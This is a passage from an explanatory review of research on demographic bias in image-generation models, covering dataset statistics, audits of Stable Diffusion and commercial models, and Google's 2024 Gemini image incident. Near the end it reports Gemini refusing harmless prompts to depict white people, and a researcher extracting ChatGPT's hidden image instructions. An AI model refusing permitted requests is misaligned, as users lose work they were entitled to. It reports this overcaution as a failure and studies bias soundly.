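| Perceived group | Relative change |
| --- | --- |
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The 206 percent figure is an increase over the number of images expected if there were no association, not the share of images with crime words in their captions. In a hypothetical collection of one million images, 20,000 show Middle Eastern people and 1,000 have a crime word in the caption. With no association, 20 of those 1,000 images would show Middle Eastern people. An increase of 206 percent raises this to about 61. The association is strong, but those 61 images are only 0.3 percent of the 20,000 that show Middle Eastern people, compared with a rate of 0.1 percent across all images.

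The figures for men and for Middle Eastern people can't be compared directly either. A group that makes up half of the images can at most double its share, but a small group can triple it. If the dataset had equal numbers of men and women, an increase of 57 percent would put men in 78.5 percent of the crime images.

The count includes any image with a listed word in its caption, whoever the word refers to. A caption containing "arrest", "prosecution" or "assault" may describe a police officer, a lawyer or a victim, and "battery" may mean a phone battery. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the body was hidden. If the race classifier similarly relied on surroundings, it might add to the effect by labelling more people in news photographs of a conflict as Middle Eastern. Neither problem seems likely to account for a tripling,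 but both make the exact number less reliable.

Scarcity does not explain the pattern. The East Asian and Middle Eastern groups are both much smaller than the White group, yet the East Asian group appears with crime words less often than expected and the Middle Eastern group far more often. *BiasIG* (2026) also argues, from model outputs, that scarcity cannot be the only cause.

### Tone and subject matter

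Girrbach and colleagues also measured the tone of the captions with VADER, a rule-based tool that scores text from negative to positive. Among captions that were not neutral, 33 percent were negative for images of men, compared with 21 percent for women. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of any racial or ethnic group, at 40 percent.

Captions for women were more positive on average but also scored higher on a hate-speech detector. This is partly because the detector's training focused on hatred of women and immigrants, and many of the captions it flagged were sexual. A model trained on these image-caption pairs can therefore learn to associate women with both positive language and sexual content.

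Girrbach and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe each person in the dataset. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text down into recurring features, to find the topics most typical of each group's descriptions. These topics included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, and markets for Southeast Asian women. For Black women, they included poverty and hunger as well as beauty and gymnastics. The topics for White people included health, ageing, pregnancy and flowers, which the researchers take as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset. Some of the stereotypes could come from the model that wrote the descriptions rather than from the images, although the researchers found few crime words in the descriptions and a generally positive tone.

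Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that in LAION-5B, angry expressions were associated with men and happy ones with women. They measured this with Ducher's Z, which allows comparison between groups of different sizes. It is 0 when two traits occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 when they overlap as much as possible. For men and anger it was 0.42. For example, if 60 percent of faces were male and 5 percent were angry, chance would make 3 percent of all faces both, and the maximum would be 5 percent. A Z of 0.42 gives 3.84 percent, so about 77 percent of the angry faces would be male. But the software that identified the expressions is right only about two-thirds of the time on its own benchmark, and it might be more likely to label a man's face as angry.

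### From captions to generated images

None of this proves that a model picks up the associations. Girrbach and colleagues tested this for gender, using words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", that occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M. For each word, they took the images with that word in the caption that showed only men or only women. The dataset bias was the share of these images that showed women. If 150 of 1,000 such images for "sailor" showed women, the dataset bias would be 0.15.

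To measure model bias, they gave Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 a prompt for each word, such as "A picture of a sailor". They kept only images of exactly one person with a clear perceived gender, and stopped once they had kept 100 images or generated 500. The model bias was the share of women among the images they kept.

They then fitted a straight line to predict model bias from dataset bias, with an R² of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. They also tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M by measuring whether each word was closer to pictures of women or of men. For this model, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the pictures used.

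They base their statement that the data predict 60 to 70 percent of gender bias on these results. The share of women varies from word to word, and R² is the fraction of this variance that the straight line accounts for. An R² of 0.64 still allows sizeable errors. The typical error is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 times the error from guessing the average share of women for every word.

The statement does not mean that the data cause 60 to 70 percent of stereotyped images, or that balancing the data would remove that much of the skew. R² also can't show whether a model makes the skew worse. If a model showed women exactly half as often as the dataset does for every word, R² would still be a perfect 1.

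Something similar happens in Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues think the true relationship is S-shaped, so a moderate skew in the data becomes an extreme one in the images. But many words that appeared mostly with women in the data produced images of mostly men. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line improved R² by only one to three percentage points, because no simple curve captures these exceptions.

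The test is also correlational. The two Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, so LAION-400M served as a stand-in for their training data. Their text encoder came from CLIP, whose training data OpenAI has not published. If the whole web tends to show male sailors, that pattern could have entered through the training images, the text encoder or both. Separating these causes would require retraining a model on altered data.

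The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White, so nobody has used this method to show that the 206 percent figure carries over into generated images. The evidence on crime words is weak even for gender. Of the 59 crime words common enough to test, all but "felony" leaned male in both the dataset and CLIP, but how strongly a word leaned male in one poorly predicted how strongly it did in the other.

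Indirect links may account for some of the variation that the linear fit does not explain. For example, suppose that few images captioned "apprentice" clearly show a person, but many of the captions also contain "mechanic", and pictures of mechanics mostly show men. A model could then learn to associate apprentices with men, even though counting the men and women in the "apprentice" images would give almost no evidence of that association. Girrbach and colleagues consider such links a promising explanation but have not measured them.

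### When captions mention gender

A better-documented explanation is that captions and prompts differ. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, began with a puzzle. Training teaches a model to match its data, so why would its images be more skewed than the data? They compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its LAION training images for 62 occupations, using four prompts and 500 generated images for each combination. For each occupation they calculated:

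amplification = |% women in generated images − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

In Smith and colleagues' engineer example, the share of women falls from 25 to 10 percent, so its distance from 50 percent grows from 25 to 40 points, an increase of 15 points. The average increase across all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68 percent of female mechanics and only 30 percent of male ones. Among engineers, women appeared in 40 percent of images whose captions mentioned gender and in 10 percent of the rest. The prompt "A photo of the face of an engineer" does not mention gender, so the fair comparison is between the images it generates and the 10 percent, and that comparison shows no amplification. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the calculation with training captions that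 were increasingly similar to the prompts.

| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
| --- | --- |
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Those most similar to the prompts, without gender words | 4.35 |

They also used the training captions themselves as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. Some of that drop is automatic, because some captions include a gender, as in "female mechanic", and the model drew the stated gender 98 percent of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a better estimate of what the model itself adds.

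With the prompt "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]", 8.72 points of amplification remained unexplained after both adjustments. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect on gender. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Seshadri and colleagues also excluded occupations that leaned towards one gender in the data and the other in the images. Girrbach and colleagues saw many words shift from women in the data to men in the images, so the average leaves out an important kind of error.

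Users see the same result, since someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only 10 percent of the time, but the remedy is different. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to look more like real prompts. If "female engineer" became "engineer" in the captions, the share of women in images captioned with the plain word would rise from 10 percent towards 25 percent. That would still be far from an even split, but it would require no new photographs.

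### What a filter removes

Developers also remove images before training, which can create a skew of its own. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) compares two GLIDE models trained with the same settings, one on the full data and the other on data with violent and sexual images removed. For the prompt "a ceo", the first model produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. Because only the data differed, this is direct evidence that changing the training data causes a change in the people a model depicts.

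OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. The company gave two possible reasons for the difference: pictures of women on the web may be sexualized more often, and its classifiers may have been biased against women. It had also set the filters to catch as many violations as possible, so they removed about 5 percent of the dataset, mostly images that broke no rule.

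If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50 to about 48 percent of their combined uses. That is a small change compared with the change in how the model depicted CEOs. The filters may have removed an especially large share of pictures of female executives, or the model may have exaggerated a small difference. OpenAI published no counts for the CEO images, so it is hard to tell which.

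To correct the problem, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50 percent of the cats and 75 percent of the dogs. Dogs are now one-third of the dataset, and counting each one twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered set:

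weight = probability of unfiltered ÷ probability of filtered

A picture with an 80 percent probability of being from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. After this correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1 percent of their original values. The method only undoes the effect of the filter, so the male majority for "a ceo" in the unfiltered data remains. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company made its sexual-content filters less selective for DALL-E 3, which gave it more training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

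### Sampling settings

The settings used to generate images can change the mix of people in them, even when the training data and model stay the same. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) first showed the effect of these settings in small models trained on data whose exact skew was known, such as handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where most images of a given digit had the same background colour. The generated images were less skewed than the data at a low guidance scale with few denoising steps, and more skewed at a high guidance scale, in line with the drift that Kim and colleagues measured for occupations.

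They then asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only the number of steps, from 6 to 250. The share of men rose from 94.9 to 98.7 percent, so women went from about one image in 20 to one in 77. An automatic estimate of human preference improved at first but soon levelled off, while the share of men kept rising. A developer could therefore use fewer steps to keep some variety without losing measurable quality.

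Roos and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that using few steps causes early numerical errors that push some images away from the most common result, and that later steps repair the picture without reversing this change. They did not calculate the share of male lawyers in LAION, so the experiment shows that the skew changes but not whether it exceeds the skew in the data. The effect is modest, since even the most favourable setting produced almost 19 men for every woman.

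### Larger datasets

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) found no sign that a bigger dataset dilutes bad associations. It compared captions from LAION-400M with captions from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The rate of hateful content, as measured by an automatic detector, was nearly 12 percent higher in the larger set.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested the effect on 14 CLIP models, some trained on LAION-400M and some on the larger set. They gave each model 597 studio portraits of people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts, and had it choose among eight labels. One label was "human being", and the others were animals or insults such as "criminal" and "suspicious person".

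In the largest model design, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 12 percent with the smaller dataset to 77 percent with the larger one. For Latino men it rose from 2 to 71 percent, for White men from 8 to 61 percent and for Asian men from 0 to 29 percent. The trend reversed in two smaller designs, and in one of them the share for Black men fell from 89 to 49 percent.

Much of the increase for men in the large design came from one insulting label replacing another. For Black men, "criminal" rose by more than 60 points, while "suspicious person" fell by about 65 and "human being" hardly changed. The model trained on less data had already labelled most of these men as suspicious. But for White women, "human being" fell by 56 points, so many more of them received an insulting label than before.

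The two datasets differed in filtering as well as size. LAION required a CLIP score of at least 0.3 for the smaller one but only 0.28 for the larger, which admitted captions that fit their images less well. Birhane and colleagues also warn that using other labels, or putting the labels in a different sentence, could reverse the results. The experiment is good evidence that more data does not reliably weaken the association between Black men and crime, but weaker evidence that more data strengthens it. It also tested classifiers, which affect image generation only indirectly, through text encoders and data filters.

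### Undisclosed training data

Most of this evidence concerns Stable Diffusion models from 2022 and the open data behind them, but the results probably apply to other datasets gathered from the web in a similar way. When Girrbach and colleagues ran their classifiers on CC12M, another open dataset with 12 million image-text pairs, they found nearly the same mix of people, with a somewhat larger share of White people. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI trained on private data from the internet, also generated mostly male CEOs.

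Models trained on similar sources can still learn different associations, though. Girrbach and colleagues describe a comparison by Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) of two CLIP models of equal size, one trained on OpenAI's private 400 million pairs and the other on LAION-400M. The model trained on LAION-400M had the stronger gender bias, and OpenAI's had the stronger racial bias. An auditor who used LAION-400M to estimate the racial bias of OpenAI's model would therefore have underestimated it.

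Outsiders usually cannot make this comparison for current commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, lists training data among the subjects companies are most secretive about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the index also added questions and companies that year. Midjourney, a well-known maker of image models, scored 14 and shares no information about its training data, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

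A company could publish useful figures without releasing any images. It needs only captions and group labels to calculate the relative change for crime words, and only captions to compare keywords before and after filtering. OpenAI counted its keywords across hundreds of millions of captions in a few minutes.

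## Audits of Stable Diffusion and its successors

Auditors can test a model without seeing its training data by giving it the same prompt many times and recording who appears in the images. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the year of the model's release. The study put ten descriptions into the prompt "A photo of the face of ..." and generated 100 images for each. Although the following descriptions named no demographic group, "an attractive person" produced faces with features such as pale skin, blue eyes or long, straight hair. "A poor person" and "a thug" produced dark-skinned faces, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards.

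They also prompted for occupations and compared the results with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. By their measure, every image of a housekeeper, nurse or flight attendant showed a woman, and 99 percent of software developers were white, compared with 56 percent of those in the US workforce. For cooks and chefs, the model reversed the real pattern instead of exaggerating it. White people make up a larger share of cooks than of chefs in the US, but most of the model's cooks were non-white and most of its chefs were white. The images instead followed the status of the jobs, since chefs have more prestige and earn nearly twice as much.

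Bianchi and colleagues used CLIP to label the generated faces. They averaged CLIP's embeddings of photographs of people who had reported their own gender and race, then labeled each generated face according to the nearest average. CLIP is also Stable Diffusion's text encoder, so the labels may share some of the model's own associations. The 99 percent figure is therefore not equivalent to a count by human viewers.

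Prompts for objects that named no country produced images closer to North American versions than to Asian or African ones, in 96 percent of cases for "a photo of a kitchen" and 99 percent for front doors. When the prompt named a nationality, the images showed an American man's car as shiny and new and an Ethiopian man's car in bad condition.

### Asking for the opposite

Rewording a prompt does not always prevent stereotypes. When Bianchi and colleagues added "from diverse cultures" to their prompts, the images of software developers and flight attendants became more varied, but the change did not work for "terrorist" or "exotic person". They suspect that the model interprets "diverse" as different from a white American default, so the added words describe features that are already part of the stereotype.

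More specific requests also failed. Most images for "a white poor person" still showed people with darker skin, with a few features such as blue eyes added. The word "white" evidently had some effect, but not enough to override the model's association of "poor" with darker skin. "An African man and his mansion" produced a simple or broken-down house. With "wealthy African man", the man wore a suit but the house was still simple or broken-down. Google's image search found a picture of an African man in front of an ornate house, so such pictures do exist online.

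OpenAI had added safeguards to DALL-E, and its images of occupations showed a range of skin tones. But the prompt "a disabled woman leading a meeting" produced a visibly disabled woman listening to someone else, while "a blonde woman leading a meeting" produced the requested scene. Bianchi and colleagues chose striking examples and did not report how often these prompts failed.

*BiasIG*, a benchmark of 47,040 prompts, tested explicit demographic instructions on eight models released between 2022 and 2024. The more advanced models followed these instructions better, especially for gender, but did worse on age. The models still struggled with scenes of two people. They failed to produce an East Asian husband with a White wife but could produce a White husband with an East Asian wife.

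### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four versions of Stable Diffusion on the same 20 occupations. They used five prompt wordings for each occupation and generated 20 images per wording with each model, for a total of 8,000 images. DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis library, labelled 76.4 percent of the people as men and the rest as women.

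Of the 20 occupations, ten are historically male and ten historically female. Women's share of the US workforce averages about 50 percent across these occupations, so a model that matched each occupation's workforce would show about as many women as men.

| Model | Images labelled as men | Average shortfall of women against the workforce (points) | Average distance from an even split (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
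| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 | 28.9 |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 | 31.5 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 | 32.5 |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 | 29.1 |

(The paper's abstract gives the average shortfall as 20 to 46 points, but the higher figure is SDXL's result for the ten historically female occupations alone.)

In the US, 82 percent of social workers are women, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced only 22 women in 100 images of social workers, a gap of 60 percentage points. (Gupta and Brown report a gap of 62 points, which does not quite match their own percentages.) The model turned a large female majority into a large male one, which goes beyond exaggerating a stereotype. Across all four models, men appeared in 57.6 percent of images for the historically female occupations.

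SD 3 Medium has the lowest share of men, but its average distance from an even split is about the same as that of SD 1.5. The drop in the share of men since SDXL came almost entirely from the historically female half of the occupations, where men fell from 65.5 to 45.2 percent of images. The overall figures imply that in the historically male half they fell only from about 96.5 to 95 percent. For pilots, the share of men rose to 98 percent, from between 80 and 88 percent in the earlier models.

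### How far to trust the labels

One author checked DeepFace's labels for 50 images by hand and agreed with 48. With a sample this small, the error rate could plausibly be as high as about 13 percent. Even if every error had mislabeled a woman as a man, men would still make up about 63 percent of the images, so the main result holds.

The four-point rise from SD 1.5 to SDXL is less certain. Gupta and Brown ran all four models at 512 by 512 pixels, but SDXL normally produces images of 1,024 by 1,024, and the lower resolution could account for part of its higher male share. They report a face in every image, but they set DeepFace to return a label even when it found none, so it would still have labelled a distant worker in a helmet.

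The researchers also measured how much the share of men varied between the five wordings. The standard deviation rose from 9.6 points in SD 1.5 to 13.3 in SD 3 Medium, which they interpret as growing sensitivity to wording. But each wording had only 20 images. If the images were independent, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 11 points for an occupation near an even split, and about 4 points for one that is 97 percent male. SD 3 Medium has more occupations near an even split, so some of the increase would occur even if wording made no difference.

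Gender is also the easiest attribute to label. *BiasIG* tested several automatic labellers against ten trained annotators on 1,000 generated images.

| Labeller | Gender correct | Race correct | Age correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| InternVL | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL after fine-tuning on faces | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

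The fine-tuned model chose among only four racial groups, none of them Latino or Middle Eastern, so its 98.6 percent figure does not cover those two groups, whose labels human annotators disagreed on most in the LAION-400M study. An auditor can rely on a general-purpose labeller to detect a large gender skew, but should check the labeller's accuracy before using it for race or age.

### How far to trust the workforce figures

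The workforce figures are also ambiguous. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor, an occupation that is about 29 percent female in the US, or a maid or housekeeper, about 89 percent female. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46 percent. The models showed women in 8 to 20 percent of images, which is below both occupations' figures, but the shortfall could be anywhere from 9 points against the figure for janitors to 81 points against the figure for maids.

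They also counted cleaners among the historically female occupations, although their own figure for women in that job is below half. Without cleaners, the share of men in the group would fall from 57.6 to about 54 percent, still a majority.

"Scientist" has a similar problem. The reference figure is 48 percent women, but that combines psychologists, about 75 percent female, with physicists, about 20 percent female. One of the four models showed women in 18 percent of its scientist images, which is far too low for scientists in general but about right if the model was drawing physicists. The workforce figures are also all for the US in 2023, while people use the models all over the world, and they do not establish whether a model should match the workforce.

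### Commercial models

Gupta and Brown tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five occupations. It showed men in 80 percent of images of programmers, compared with 97 to 100 percent for the Stable Diffusion models, but every construction worker it showed was a man. With 20 images per occupation, most of these percentages could be off by about 20 points.

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) ran a larger test with prompts that named no occupation. The test covered Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as available in late January 2026. Each model received each of four prompts 400 times: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", all followed by "photorealistic". DeepFace labelled 93.7 percent of the people in Gemini's images as women and 70.6 percent of those in GPT's images as men.

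The share of men in GPT's images depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Men made up 99.2 percent of images for "a human being", 92 percent for "an individual", 63.7 percent for "a person" and only 27.5 percent for "someone". An auditor who tested only "someone" would have concluded that the model favours women. Gemini showed mostly women for all four terms. Balestri suggests that Google may have over-corrected an earlier male bias, but tested both systems from the outside and could not confirm this.

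The racial makeup of the images was similar for both models, and DeepFace labelled about 96 percent of all the people as white. It labelled nobody as Black in Gemini's 1,600 images, and it labelled someone as Black in 38 of GPT's images.

Gemini's images for "a person" averaged 5.1 on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 for the lightest skin to 10 for the darkest, yet DeepFace labelled nearly all the people in them as white. The classifier may have mislabelled some of them. Balestri also noticed blush and warm-toned make-up on many of the women, which would darken their measured skin tone. GPT's averages were between 3.4 and 3.9, so the evidence that it defaults to light-skinned people does not depend on the race labels.

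### Scarce data and learned associations

If a group rarely appears in the training data, a model might fail to show it. *BiasIG* calls this ignorance and contrasts it with discrimination, which it defines as linking favourable concepts to privileged groups and unfavourable ones to marginalized groups. To tell them apart, it uses pairs of opposite prompts, such as "a rich person" and "a poor person", and compares a group's share of each set of images with a reference share.

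Suppose that the reference share for White people is 20 percent. A model that shows them in 70 percent of the "rich" images and 60 percent of the "poor" ones is over-representing them everywhere, which counts as ignorance. If they appear in 70 percent of the "rich" images and 5 percent of the "poor" ones, the two errors have opposite directions, which counts as discrimination. Each model's score starts at 0.5, and each pair moves it by:

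change = *k* × [(*p* − *r*)² + (*q* − *r*)²]

Here *p* and *q* are the group's shares for the favourable and unfavourable prompts, *r* is the reference share and *k* is a weight. Discrimination adds this amount and ignorance subtracts it. In the second case above, this adds *k* × (0.5² + 0.15²), or about 0.27*k*.

All eight models scored between 0.62 and 0.66, which indicates discrimination. Scarcity alone would make a small group rare in both sets of images, so it can't explain why the group becomes more common when the prompt is unfavourable. *BiasIG* also reports that PixArt-Σ, which was trained on much less data than the other models, was the furthest from the reference shares overall but had a discrimination score similar to those of the larger models.

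This argument rules out a general shortage of pictures of a group, but not a shortage of particular combinations. If the data contain many pictures of poor Black people and few of rich Black people, a model could learn the stereotype from that gap. SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, showed women in 51 percent of images for "tennis player", but in only 22 percent when the prompt specified a South Asian player. *BiasIG* similarly suggests that this is because the training data contain few South Asian women athletes. Adding photographs of a group would therefore help little if they repeated the existing pattern, as the captions with crime words in LAION-400M suggest they might.

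### Prompts that mention disability

*Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) tests how text-to-image models depict disabled people. Its benchmark, INCLUDE-BENCH, has 352 prompts, such as "Photo of a disabled person reading a book". The prompts cover two general terms, "disabled" and "impaired", and five specific groups, including blind, deaf and mobility-impaired people, with matching prompts that mention no impairment. The researchers generated 20 images per prompt with each of 17 models, two of them commercial, for a total of 119,680 images.

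Software cropped each image to the largest person and sorted the crops into ten clusters by appearance. In two clusters, the automatic captions most often mentioned wheelchairs. The cluster sizes imply that these two contained about 80 percent of the images for mobility-impaired people and more than 70 percent of those for "disabled". Not every image in a cluster need contain a wheelchair, but the pattern matches what reporters found in Sora's videos. It is a poor summary of disability, since cognitive impairments are the most common kind among US adults. (The benchmark leaves them out because they are less visible.)

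The demographic mix also changed when the models depicted disability. Lichtenberg and colleagues found that older white women appeared 19.6 times as often in images of mobility-impaired people as in images of people without an impairment, while young white women appeared less than a quarter as often. The exact ratios are uncertain because a general-purpose model labeled the ages, and such models were weak on age in *BiasIG*'s test. A ratio near 20 is also easier to reach when a group is rare in the comparison images.

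The images with wheelchairs and blindfolds had the highest CLIP scores for prompts that mention disability, so a developer who used CLIP to pick the images that best fit the word "disabled" would tend to pick stereotypical ones. The wheelchair clusters also had the least variety.

Lichtenberg and colleagues also used CLIP to estimate how warm and competent the people looked, by measuring whether each image was closer to words such as "friendly" and "smart" or to words such as "cold" and "lazy". Images for "disabled", "impaired" and "mobility impaired" scored lowest on both. Showing the person doing something raised the competence score most. These scores are weaker evidence than the wheelchair counts because CLIP may itself link wheelchairs with incompetence, whatever the person's expression. No disabled people rated the images, but the researchers plan to include them as raters in later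 work.

### Skin tone across 93 stigmatised identities

In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025), Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan tested how Stable Diffusion depicts 93 stigmatised identities from a list that psychologists had drawn up. The list includes ethnic groups, illnesses, religions, drug use, homelessness and having a criminal record. For each identity, they generated 50 images with SD 1.5, SD 2.1 and SDXL, always asking for a front-facing photo in daylight with a neutral background. They also generated images of "a person" with no stigma mentioned.

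Researchers measured skin colour directly instead of assigning a race. Lightness runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. Variety is the average colour difference between each image's skin tone and the mean skin tone for its prompt. People can hardly tell two skin tones apart when the colour difference is 5 or less.

| Prompt | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightness, all stigmatised identities | 66.6 | 59.5 | 57.4 |
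| Lightness, ethnic identities | 62.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 |
| Lightness, no stigma mentioned | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Variety, all stigmatised identities | 8.2 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Variety, ethnic identities | 7.2 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Variety, no stigma mentioned | 8.0 | 8.4 | 4.8 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that newer versions associate stigma more strongly with darker skin and make stigmatised people look more alike, but the table supports only part of this. Skin darkened and variety fell by almost as much when the prompt mentioned no stigma, so most of the change affects everyone SDXL draws. The reduced variety is still a loss, because 50 people with nearly the same skin tone represent few groups well.

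Average skin lightness for the ethnic identities fell by 13 points from SD 1.5 to SDXL, compared with about 9 points for all the identities together. For Black or African American people it fell from 45.9 in SD 2.1 to 32.7 in SDXL, so the newer model exaggerates a trait it links to the group. SD 2.1 and SDXL also gave multiracial people dark skin on average, although most multiracial people in the US have some white ancestry. Wilson and colleagues compare this to the "one-drop rule", which assigned people of mixed ancestry to the more marginalized group.

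Lighting can affect all these measurements, even when the prompt specifies daylight. The software that located the skin was trained on photographs of celebrities, and the prompts used only one wording for each identity.

### Effects on viewers

Bianchi and colleagues cite research linking repeated exposure to stereotyped images with discrimination and hostility, but they did not test this on viewers. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025) reports a preregistered survey experiment in which racial and gender bias fell among people who saw an inclusive set of generated faces and rose among people who saw a non-inclusive set. Telling participants that the faces were AI-generated made no difference, so labelling such images may not prevent the effect.

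Experiments with image search have produced similar findings. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) found that changing the mix of men and women in search results shifted people's estimates of the real workforce. People also rated results more highly when they matched the stereotype for the job, so training a model on human preferences could reinforce stereotypes. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) found in *Online images amplify gender bias* that participants who searched for images of occupations came away with more gender-biased beliefs than those who searched for written descriptions.

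Together these studies make an effect on beliefs likely, but they do not measure its size after years of ordinary exposure, when people also see colleagues, films and news photographs. They also do not show that people went on to treat anyone differently, for example in hiring.

### What has changed in newer models

*Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024 and found that general-purpose models were becoming less biased. But it used prompts for 100 random objects and defined bias partly as showing things that the prompt did not mention, such as a tree behind a requested apple. It did not measure whether, for example, models show surgeons mostly as men. The finding suggests that general-purpose models were getting better at following prompts, but it is not evidence about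 demographic associations.

The clearest improvement in the demographic audits is for some jobs held mostly by women. Men made up 76 to 83 percent of teachers in the three earlier versions of Stable Diffusion and 45 percent in SD 3 Medium. Men also made up 45 percent of social workers in SD 3 Medium. Both figures are close enough to half that a larger sample might put either one above it. Models have also become better at following prompts that state a person's gender or race, so users can more easily correct stereotypes themselves.

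The association between being White and being attractive has not weakened. In *BiasIG*, 79 percent of SD 1.5's images for "an attractive person" showed White people, as did 95 percent of SDXL's and all of PixArt-Σ's. Gupta and Brown found that the White share of workers in generated images also rose slightly, from 57 percent in SD 1.5 to 62 percent in SD 3 Medium, but they did not check the race labels, which DeepFace assigned.

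The link between poverty and dark skin that Bianchi and colleagues saw in 2022 grew stronger in the next two versions. When Wilson and colleagues prompted for a working-class or poor person, the images had an average lightness of 61 in SD 1.5, 53 in SD 2.1 and 38 in SDXL. The SDXL images were about 20 points darker than that model's images of a person with no stigma mentioned. This evidence comes from one prompt with 50 images per model, but the change is far larger than the general darkening across versions.

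Faster versions of a model can also lose some of its progress. Developers make them by distillation, which trains a new model to produce a similar image in fewer steps. *BiasIG* gave SDXL a score of 89.3 for how closely the people in its images matched the reference populations, where higher is better. Three distilled versions scored between 85.8 and 87.8, so an audit of SDXL alone would have missed the drop in versions that many people run.

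## Google's Gemini in 2024: rewriting prompts and choosing a target

The best-known attempt by a company to correct these skews in a released product went wrong in February 2024, three weeks after Google gave its Gemini app an image generator that could draw people. Users complained that it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and appeared to refuse to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). The pictures went viral. Google switched off images of people on February 22 and explained itself the next day, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the offence and bias in some responses "completely unacceptable" in a staff note, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024).

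### What the companies disclosed

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) named two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which accounts for the Vikings. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts, which accounts for the missing white people. Raghavan wrote that a request for someone walking a dog may return a range of people, but a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or a scene from a particular historical setting should return what the user asked for.

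Raghavan named the underlying image model, Imagen 2, but did not say what the tuning involved. NPR took it to mean fine-tuning, while *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu et al., 2024) attributes such failures to diversity instructions added to prompts. Either method could produce an image of a Black Viking, so prompt rewriting is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the Gemini images.

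OpenAI had made a similar change to DALL-E 2 in July 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique applied "at the system level" when a prompt mentions a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter." After the change, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so the share could have risen from 1 to 12 percent or from 8 to 96 percent.

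OpenAI did not explain the technique either. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that users on OpenAI's developer forum concluded that month that the company was changing their prompts. There is better evidence of rewriting from December 2023, when Derek Leben extracted ChatGPT instructions directing GPT-4 to give people in image descriptions a gender and an ancestry, with "EQUAL probability" for different ancestries. Leben and Vincent Conitzer reported that the rule had disappeared a month later. These instructions don't establish how the 2022 change or Gemini worked.

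### Rewriting a prompt

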